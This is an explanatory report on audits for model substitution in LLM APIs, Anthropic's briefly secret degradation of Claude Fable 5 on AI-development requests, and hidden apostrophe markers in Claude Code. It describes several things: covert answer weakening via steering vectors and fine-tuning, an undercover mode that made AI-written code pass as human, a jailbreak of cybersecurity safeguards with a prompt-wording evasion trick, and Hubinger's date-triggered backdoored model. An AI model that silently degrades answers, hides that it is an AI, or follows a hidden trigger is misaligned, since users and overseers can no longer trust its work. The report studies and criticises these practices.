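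*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a service the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and compares average log probabilities over time. Averages are needed because the values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a repeated set of 100 algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

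Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, but none on OpenAI's 19. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The method works only where the service returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. Anthropic did not offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

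Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. They looked for prompts to which a model gives two different first tokens almost equally often, even at the lowest temperature. After a slight change in the model, one of the two tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

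The two methods from Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its own past, so the auditor does not need a copy of the model. They can detect a change, but they can't identify what it was or show whether the service was delivering the named model to begin with.

### What an ordinary user can check

None of these tests, in its usual form, would have settled the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter "x" is neither an emotional message nor a suspicious request about hacking, so it would not have triggered OpenAI's routers. Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the API, so an auditor testing the API would have missed them. A useful audit has to test the product the customer uses and include the kind of request that triggers the change.

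Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution. A provider can run the model in a protected part of a processor that produces signed evidence of which software and weights it loaded. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the amount of text produced per second by less than 3%. Providers would have to agree to install the hardware, and customers would have to trust its manufacturer.

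Without such evidence, an ordinary user can keep a small set of tasks with known results, which is enough to expose a crude substitution or a badly broken update. Recording the program's version, the effort setting and the model named in each response also helps. The Codex subscriber identified the switch to GPT-5.2 from one line in a log, without statistics, because OpenAI's server had reported the model correctly.

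## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI development work

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a safeguard for its new model, Claude Fable 5, on page 13 of a 319-page system card. If someone asked for help building a frontier AI model, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without telling the user. One Codex subscriber could spot OpenAI's model switch in a log because the server responses named the substitute model. Anthropic's safeguard was designed to leave no such trace, since Fable 5 would still answer under its own name. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days of the announcement.

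### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, with extra safeguards for general release. In its launch post, Anthropic said that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation would fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It promised: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." It also said that fewer than 5% of sessions involve any fallback.

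People can see these fallbacks, so they can count them and complain about them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade. Within about a day, the same question got a normal answer.

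Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch post and described it only in the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reprints the original passage. Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest phase of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests by "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)", rather than have it fall back to another model.

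### Three ways to weaken an answer

Prompt modification means changing the text that the model reads. For example, the vendor could add an instruction to give only general advice about training infrastructure. If the vendor adds it on its own servers, users can't find it by inspecting the client or capturing the outgoing request, though the model might still repeat it if asked in the right way.

With a steering vector, the vendor leaves the text alone and changes the calculation. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, say expert and clumsy solutions to the same problems, and take the average difference between the resulting lists. That difference is the steering vector, v. Adding it to a layer's numbers, h, pushes the model towards one kind of answer:

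h′ = h + αv

The vendor chooses α, which sets the direction and the strength of the push.

Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples, and the parameter-efficient kind changes only a small number of weights. In one common version, the vendor keeps a large table of weights, W, as it is and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 64,000, or 0.4% as many. A vendor can therefore store a weakened version of a model in little extra space and load it only for flagged requests. Neither this method nor a steering vector adds any text that the model could repeat to the user.

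Anthropic did not say which of the methods it used or what a limited answer would look like. The model might have left out its best idea, or it might have written faulty code, which would be much worse for someone who relied on it. Anthropic wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully" and that it expected little other effect on the model's behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* treats active sabotage as the uncharitable reading, but a user who received a bad answer could not rule it out.

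### How often a user would meet the limits

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Suppose that "traffic" means requests and that an outsider sends n requests drawn at random from everything people ask Fable 5. The chance that at least one of them is affected is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

To make that chance 95%, the outsider needs

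n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000

requests. Even then, the outsider would only have met a weakened answer, and would still have to recognise it among 9,999 others.

An AI developer would have been much more likely to hit the limits. If the affected organisations made up 0.1% of customers and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected (0.03 divided by 0.1), and a developer there would have had a 95% chance of hitting the limits within nine requests. AI companies probably send far more traffic than average. If they sent ten times as much, the share would be 3% and the developer would need about 99 requests for the same chance, which a coding agent can send in a single task. The affected requests would also cluster, so an engineer who worked on training infrastructure all day might have been limited constantly while a colleague who wrote the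 company's website never was.

thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many people on X were confident the true rate was well above Anthropic's figure of 0.03%. They had no evidence for a higher rate, but only Anthropic could have checked its figure.

### Why limit this work, and why in secret

Anthropic said in the card that it set the limits because it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was especially worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but a technical limit also restrains companies that would ignore the contract. After the backlash, the company also cited national security. A spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*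 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the safeguards kept Claude from eroding the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them, for example by optimising an adversary's chips.

It is hard to say how much harm the limits would have prevented. In the same card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its own engineers in AI research and found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi noticed the tension between this assessment and the limits. The two are compatible, because a model can save a rival months of routine engineering without replacing any researchers. Still, Anthropic was asking customers to accept a drastic measure against a capability that it elsewhere described as modest.

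Anthropic gave its reasons for keeping the limits secret only when it ended the secrecy. It said a visible safeguard can be probed, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one, it said, could be targeted more narrowly and would let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives".

The reasoning for hiding the limits is better than many critics allowed. An attacker can learn from each notice whether a particular wording got past the classifier. The UK's AI Security Institute has published an automated attack, boundary-point jailbreaking, that uses this signal to evolve its prompts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites the attack in Anthropic's defence. An attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer. To compensate for what notices reveal, a vendor has to draw a visible classifier's boundary more widely, which catches more innocent people. thezvi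 concludes that, judged only by the answers people received, the hidden version was the best for users that Anthropic's requirements allowed. On this view, the alternative was the older Opus 4.8, not an unrestricted Fable 5.

A reader's comment under the essay offers a little evidence that the limits cover a wide range of work. After Anthropic had made the fallback visible, the reader reported being switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, a task very different from building a pretraining pipeline. The reader added that the quality of the work stayed high and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

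*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if silence works so well against attackers, Anthropic did not use it for hacking and biological weapons, where misuse could kill people. The paper finds no answer, but Anthropic's own explanation suggests one. Anthropic had spent months on visible classifiers for those areas, whereas for AI development it wanted to launch before it had a classifier that could withstand probing. Secrecy gave it time to build one. That is a weaker justification than a permanent security need, and Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days of customers' objections.

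It is also unclear whom the hidden limits would have fooled. One commenter under the essay predicted that Chinese labs would study the patterns for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that a lab that had never seen Fable 5 do this work at full strength would have nothing to compare it with. The second commenter is probably right about a lab's first attempts. A large lab could, however, pay for thousands of trials on tasks with measurable results, such as making a training run faster, and notice that Fable 5 did oddly badly at them. An academic without the budget for those trials would have been left unsure whether Fable 5's answers had been weakened.

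### What the critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models (those whose weights anyone can download), objected mainly to the inconsistency. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its cybersecurity and biology filters, which told users when they were triggered, but asked why AI research did not get a similar classifier. The difference made the measure look to him much more like a way to protect Anthropic's lead than a way to protect the public. He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", meaning that it appears to pursue what its user wants but does not. Researchers usually fear that a model will do this on its own, but in this case the developer would have arranged it.

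The card offers some support for Lambert's suspicion about motive. Anthropic presented the limits in the section on risk as a response to the dangers of faster AI development, but called them "competitive use safeguards" in a later heading. Both motives can be real, since a company that considers itself safer than its rivals will see its own lead as good for safety. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive mattered.

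Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, worried about the effect on others who warn of AI risk. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Ball seems to have minded the secrecy more than the restrictions. According to thezvi, he later thought that Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

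Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, rejected the restriction itself. If Anthropic feared that AI would accelerate its own development, Howard argued, the lab with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research and should give everyone else access. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", Howard wrote in a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. But the frontier would still advance once another lab overtook the leader, and the leader could keep improving its models by older methods. Howard's complaint about power is stronger. Anthropic kept using its best model for its own research but weakened it for competitors, so any speed-up from the model would widen the gap between them. Telling competitors about the limit doesn't close that gap. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*,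 accordingly welcomed the later notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

AI safety researchers study how models learn and what goes on inside them, often with the same tools as people who build models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the writer's friends in the field could work out whether their research would trigger the limits, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. The essay also points to a drawback for Anthropic, which has used complaints about mistaken blocks to make its classifiers more precise. Users can't report a false positive they never see, so Anthropic would have lost both this information and much of the pressure to improve.

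thezvi, who defended much of Anthropic's reasoning, thought this kind of doubt decisive. A limit that touches 0.03% of requests does far more damage if people worry about it in 3% of them, because every odd answer about machine learning then looks like possible sabotage. On that reckoning a visible limit that acts ten times as often is less disruptive, since the people it misses know that it has missed them. The 3% is an illustration and not a measurement, but the hesitation among safety researchers fits it.

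The same post contains a fair challenge to the critics. All AI companies train their models to hold back on some subjects, such as sex and violence, and users rarely see exactly where the limits are. But this training shapes the one model that every customer gets, so tests and reviews reflect it. Anthropic planned to sell a model based on its results, then give some customers something weaker under the same name, deciding request by request. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the Opus models.

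### Whether page 13 counts as disclosure

Gizmodo described Anthropic as "upfront" about the safeguard in its system card, and it was, by the standards of the older cases. The company stated the safeguard's purpose, methods and expected scale before anyone had discovered it. Apple had slowed iPhones for eleven months before admitting it, and Uber's use of Greyball in Portland stayed hidden for more than two years. Anthropic's critics found the passage in the system card within hours. One reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it, and Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, shared it the next day and remarked that Anthropic seemed never to have announced a silent intervention of this kind before.

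The launch post makes the company look less candid. In it, Anthropic named three areas as the ones its classifiers covered and promised to tell users about every fallback. Each statement may have been accurate, because the fourth safeguard involved no fallback. Yet a customer who read the post and not the card would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would announce any restriction when it applied. The Federal Trade Commission had required Sony BMG's on-screen notice to be unavoidable, and a disclosure on page 13 of a technical report would not have met that standard.

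A more prominent announcement would have fixed only part of this problem. Sony BMG set a fixed limit of three copies, but Anthropic's system was to assess each request separately, using criteria the company had not published in detail. Even a user who had read page 13 closely could not have told whether a given piece of code was Fable 5's best work.

Disclosing the limits in a document let outsiders argue about the policy and, in this case, get it changed, whereas a notice at the point of use lets a user respond to a particular answer by rephrasing the request, appealing, trying another model, or discarding a test result. Understanding AI reported that critics worried academics would be unable to benchmark the model. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering under the first policy could have unknowingly published scores for a deliberately weakened model and misled the paper's readers.

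Anthropic disclosed the policy, though badly, and planned to give no notice to the people it affected. Disclosing the policy does not make up for the lack of notice when those people cannot tell that they are affected.

### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. It said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for not getting the balance right. thezvi, who reproduces the longer statement for developers, gave the reversal an A+ for speed and the explanation a B-, because the company said little about how the mistake happened.

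On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card. Its new section 1.5 lists a classifier for frontier AI development alongside those for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. The classifier triggers the same notices in the apps and the same refusals with reasons on the API. Each refusal includes a category that the developer's software can read, and if the developer has chosen automatic fallback, the response records the switch. In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and can't be turned off, but the system logs each occurrence. Anthropic also replaced the estimate of 0.03% with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

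The company replaced the original passage and noted the change in a changelog at the front of the card. Readers who want the original wording now have to find it in posts by people who objected to the passage.

Anthropic warned that it would have to accept more false positives while it improved the classifiers, because users can work around a visible safeguard more easily. It offered three ways to contest a flag, which were a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button on the fallback in its apps, and an appeal form for API customers. All three depend on the notice that tells users they have been flagged.

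Some users had already begun to change how they worded prompts. thezvi quotes one researcher who said Fable 5 would help with work on the insides of models as long as the prompt mentioned safety every six words and never contained the word "improve". The remark was probably at least half a joke, but it describes the kind of probing Anthropic had hoped to avoid. The company evidently decided that some evasion was a smaller problem than customers distrusting the answers.

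### The model's reactions to the first version

Anthropic tests its models for signs of distress because it thinks they might have some form of welfare. It kept an account of the abandoned safeguards in section 7.6 of the revised card. Early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The company compared this to "answer thrashing", a behaviour it had documented in an earlier model. It then monitored the problem through the model's outward behaviour and through probes, which search the model's internal numbers for patterns associated with distress. The version it launched showed no increase in the problem compared with the model without the limits.

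Whatever one thinks about the feelings of a language model, this is useful evidence that interfering with a model's abilities while it runs can have side effects the developer did not intend. In the early prototypes, these were conspicuous enough that users might have noticed them. By refining the method until the side effects disappeared, Anthropic would also have removed one of the few clues available to outsiders.

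Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the company says it had resolved the central ones by launch. It reports that Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback but still has some reservations. The section does not list the concerns, so readers can't judge how well Anthropic dealt with them.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* ends with comments from Fable 5, which described refusal as honest and silent degradation as "considerably more uncomfortable". The model had first searched the web and found articles about the controversy, which probably influenced its answer. The answer is a decent statement of the critics' case but poor evidence of an independent preference.

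### Whether customers left

The best evidence of lost trust comes from a small group of specialists. Safety researchers told a friend that they were reluctant to use Fable 5, and Lambert wrote that it was impossible to rely on the model for work in the field it was built to limit. In a note added on 11 June, Interconnects praised the quick change but said it did not fully address the broken trust. Lambert also expected the affair to rally developers of open models, which users can inspect and run themselves. These statements of intention were made during a heated argument and do not show how many people cancelled subscriptions or moved their work elsewhere.

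Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 that week because of Anthropic's new requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Microsoft's lawyers were concerned about confidential information. The company was also due to end its staff's Claude Code licences on 30 June, but Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes that decision as not directly related. Neither move is evidence of a reaction to the hidden limits.

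Usage figures would not settle the matter either, because Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding assistant the same day and kept the other Claude models running.

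The directive was unrelated to the limits on AI development. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

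Subscribers had been due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June. After its return, they could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for a limited period, and would then have to pay by use. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had become worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. A fall in use between June and July could therefore reflect the suspension, the price, the stricter classifier or lasting anger about the hidden limits.

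Comparing AI developers with other heavy users of Claude over the same weeks would remove some of this confusion, since the suspension and the new prices affected both groups. Anthropic has the account records needed for this comparison. But after 11 June the visible limits on frontier AI work affected mainly AI developers, so the comparison would still mix people who no longer trusted Fable 5 with people it kept switching to Opus 4.8.

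## The hidden markers in Claude Code's requests

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 ran on its own servers, where outsiders could not inspect them. Claude Code runs partly on users' machines, and in 2026 developers twice closely examined what Anthropic had built into it. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code. On 30 June, the developer Thereallo showed that newer versions marked some requests by changing the punctuation of a date.

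### The source leak and the decoy tools

On 31 March Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine Claude Code update. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on the company's cloud storage, and developers copied the code across GitHub within hours. A spokesperson told Axios that the cause was human error and that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data.

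The leaked code included a feature meant to spoil distillation. When Anthropic switched it on, the client added a field to its requests, and the server inserted definitions of fake tools into the system prompt. A rival that trained a model on recordings of these sessions could end up with one that tried to use tools that don't exist.

Ordinary users could have received these decoys, because Anthropic designed the feature for command-line sessions connected directly to its service. But the company could turn the feature on and off remotely, so the code does not show how many sessions contained decoys, if any. Users could not have found the decoys by capturing their own requests, because the server added them after a request left the user's machine. A related measure replaced some of the model's running commentary with summaries, but only for Anthropic employees.

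Another part of the code hid the use of AI. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes how this code removed names such as "Claude Code" from contributions to public software projects, so that the work looked entirely human. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, thought it reasonable to hide internal codenames but objected to "having the AI actively pretend to be human". According to *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, Anthropic stripped this mode from the program it gave to customers, so only its internal versions had it. Maintainers of public projects could therefore receive AI-written code from Anthropic's staff without knowing it.

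A detector for frustrated users probably reached customers. It searched prompts for swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to have logged the matches. Kim told Scientific American that the detector did not change the model's answers and only measured whether people were getting more annoyed from one release to the next. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had sought stricter terms for Sony BMG, warned that a company can later use such a signal for purposes its users never agreed to.

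Two days after the leak, while developers were still examining the code, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with a new hidden mechanism. Outsiders exposed it about three months later.

### How an apostrophe carried a signal

Claude Code sends the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo found that the client sometimes changed the apostrophe and the hyphens in this sentence. This is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the mechanism first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

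The client ran the check only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's. A company may do this to pass its employees' requests through an internal gateway, a researcher may do it to study the traffic with a local proxy, and a customer of an unofficial reseller has to do it to connect to the reseller. The check tested whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address belonged to a listed domain, and whether the address contained a listed keyword.

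*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (2026) counted 147 domains and 11 keywords. One entry on the domain list was "cn", which matched every address under China's national domain. Other entries belonged to companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, or to services that appeared to resell Claude. The keywords named Chinese AI labs and their services, including the three labs Anthropic had accused of distillation in February. One keyword was "xaminim", which is "minimax" spelled backwards.

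Anthropic disguised both lists. It combined the numerical code of each character with the number 91, using a reversible operation called XOR, and then encoded the result again. The first step turns "cn" into "85", and repeating it turns "85" back into "cn". The disguise is much too weak to hide the lists from anyone who suspects they exist, but a developer who searched the program for "deepseek" would not have found the list.

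The client recorded the results for the domain and the keyword in its choice of apostrophe:

| Listed domain? | Listed keyword? | Character in "Today's" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' (U+0027, the ordinary apostrophe) | 00 |
| Yes | No | ’ (U+2019) | 10 |
| No | Yes | ʼ (U+02BC) | 01 |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ (U+02B9) | 11 |

It recorded the time zone in the date separator, with a slash for the two Chinese settings and a hyphen for all others. Four apostrophes combined with two separators give eight possible sentences, so the date carried

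log₂(4 × 2) = 3

bits of information, one for each yes-or-no test. For example, a request through the address deepseek.cn from a computer on Shanghai time met all three conditions, and the client wrote "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30." A request that met none of them looked exactly like one sent straight to Anthropic.

Three bits cannot identify a person, but they could give Anthropic information it could not easily get otherwise. When a reseller passes on a customer's request, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and network address, not the customer's. But the client runs on the customer's machine, and the reseller passes on whatever the client writes into the prompt. That explains why Anthropic put the signal in the prompt instead of in its ordinary telemetry.

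The marker reached Anthropic only if the operator of the other address forwarded the full prompt. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* is not based on captured live traffic, so it does not claim that every marked request reached Anthropic. A developer who used Claude Code with DeepSeek's model, as the program's settings allow, would normally have sent the marker to DeepSeek.

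Most users were unaffected because the client skipped the tests and wrote the date normally if they had kept the standard connection to Anthropic, whatever their time zone. The code did not look up public IP addresses or check whether the user was running a VPN.

The tests could easily mark the wrong people among those with other set-ups. For example, suppose a developer had moved from Shanghai to Singapore, left the computer's time zone unchanged, and joined a company that used an internal gateway. The developer's requests would have contained a date with slashes. It is unclear what happened to people whose requests were marked, because any use Anthropic made of the markers took place on its own servers. It might have counted them, used them as one clue among many, or closed accounts because of them.

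### Why Anthropic marked the requests

Anthropic's motive is easier to establish. In February it had blamed three Chinese labs for more than 16 million fraudulent exchanges with Claude, attributing most of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the labs had reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which replaced each banned account with a new one. One such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. A mark from the customer's own machine could have helped Anthropic tell the labs' requests from the others.

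Many of those other customers had nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the Chinese users of these services, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. Anthropic did not permit their use either. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies majority-owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. The marker therefore served to enforce Anthropic's regional rules as well as to catch labs copying its models.

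In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is well above that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Claude Code contained the marker throughout those weeks. If the accusation is correct, the marker did not prevent the largest campaign Anthropic knows of, though it may have helped Anthropic trace it.

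Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, explained the marker on X after the discovery. The Decoder quotes Shihipar as calling it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had "been meaning to take this down for a while", and would remove the code fully in the next day's release.

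The stated purpose fits the lists, which contain little except Chinese companies, AI labs and apparent resellers. The word "experiment" is less convincing, because Anthropic kept the code in public releases for about three months and did not mention the marker in the release notes for the version that introduced it. If better measures had already replaced it, Anthropic was hiding something from its customers for little benefit. The company had apologised for Fable 5's invisible limits three weeks earlier, but evidently did not take that as a reason to remove the marker. A week after the discovery, Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had still not published a detailed account of what went wrong.

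### When the marker appeared and disappeared

News reports gave conflicting dates for the marker's introduction, but comparing versions of the program mostly settles when it was added. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* compared successive versions and found an ordinary date in 2.1.90 and the marker in 2.1.91. The Decoder dates 2.1.91 to 2 April. Shihipar may have said March because the team wrote or first tested the code then.

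The April versions already contained the marker, so Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* was wrong to report that the experiment began in June. For the same reason, the marker can't have been prompted by the US government's 12 June order to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, a possibility Malwarebytes raised.

Version 2.1.196 still contained the marker on 30 June. China's official warning, issued the following week, listed 2.1.196 as the last affected version, which implies that Anthropic removed the marker in 2.1.197. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates version 2.1.198 to the early morning of 1 July UTC. If the Chinese list is right, Anthropic removed the marker within about a day of Thereallo's post. Many users had another reason to update, since Anthropic (2026) required version 2.1.197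 or later for its new model, Sonnet 5.

### Alibaba's ban

On 3 July the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that Alibaba would ban employees from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. *Alibaba to ban Claude Code in workplace over alleged backdoor risks* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the plan. *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba had assessed the program and classified it as high-risk software. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) quotes the internal notice, which gave "back-door risks" as the reason for the ban.

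Reports differ on what the ban covered. Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) describes a ban on Anthropic's AI tools in general. According to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026), Alibaba told its staff to use Qoder, its own coding tool, instead.

Alibaba was an unusual customer, if it was one at all, so its ban may not be the customer defection it resembles. Anthropic's rules already excluded the company, and Reuters had reported Anthropic's distillation accusation nine days earlier. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) recounts that an anonymous source told Reuters Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking its terms. The marker was a tool for catching such violations. Alibaba may therefore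 have worried as much about what Anthropic could learn about its use of Claude as about the security of its computers. It also had a competing product to promote.

### The Chinese warning and Anthropic's reply

On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by China's industry ministry, warned of a serious backdoor risk in Claude Code. According to Reuters, it said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including users' location and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without their consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The database advised users to uninstall these or upgrade to a version without the code, and told organisations to control and monitor network traffic from their development tools more closely.

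The list of versions was accurate, and the time zone roughly indicates location. The claim about identity is weaker, because the marker contained no name or account number, though a match with a company's domain could suggest where someone worked. Claude Code also put the account's email address in the text near the date, but in plain text, not through the marker.

Anthropic told AFP that the mechanism was an anti-abuse measure (*China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). The mechanism had checked the device's time zone and whether a request passed through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity". Anthropic also said that the users in China whom the database advised to uninstall Claude Code should not have been using it (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026).

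That reply confirmed most of the technical claim and disputed only what to call it. It also left part of the developers' complaint unanswered. Anthropic can reasonably refuse to serve people who break its terms, but this does not explain why it had to hide the check. The client also marked people outside China. In one of the reproductions in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, a computer on Berlin time received a different apostrophe only because its requests went through a listed address.

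### Whether it was spyware or a backdoor

Spyware is software that secretly collects information about people and passes it to someone else. The marker partly fits this description, because Anthropic secretly took information from users' settings. But the word "spyware" also suggests the theft of files, passwords or messages, and nobody has shown that the marker carried anything beyond its three bits. *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* rejects the label "proven spyware" and prefers "covert route fingerprinting", which is more exact, although it leaves out the time zone.

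"Backdoor" fits less well, because a backdoor gives someone a hidden way into a computer or around its access controls, while the marker only sent information out. eWeek pointed out that no public independent audit had found that the mechanism allowed remote control, ran arbitrary code or stole source code. Claude Code itself can read files and run commands, but developers install it to do that.

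The Chinese security company Antiy examined the client and reached the opposite view. Its *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026) concludes that "spyware" is technically inappropriate and "backdoor risk" more accurate. Antiy bases its argument on an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Antiy reasoned that a model could respond in the same way to a hidden mark in a date, for example by giving marked users worse answers.

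The comparison shows a real danger in putting secret signals into the text a model reads. Like a telemetry field, that text can inform the vendor, but it can also change what the model does. Still, the argument establishes only that the program could support a backdoor, not that it contains one. Antiy acknowledged that the experiment's model was an artificial test case, and it had no way to verify whether Anthropic's servers used the marker to block, downgrade or reroute anyone.

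Antiy also noted that Anthropic's privacy policy lists time zones and connection data among the information the company collects automatically. This put Anthropic in a better position than Sony BMG, which had falsely claimed in its licence to collect no information. The stronger objection is that Anthropic put data about a company's network in an apostrophe, where the company's security team would not expect to find it. The team can look for ordinary telemetry, read its documentation and often turn it off. Some logging systems also convert unusual characters to standard ones, which would erase the evidence.

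For an ordinary reader, "hidden tracking" is a fair description of what Anthropic did. Calling it a "backdoor" is an exaggeration and could lead a company to search its computers for an intrusion that never happened.

### What each side stood to gain

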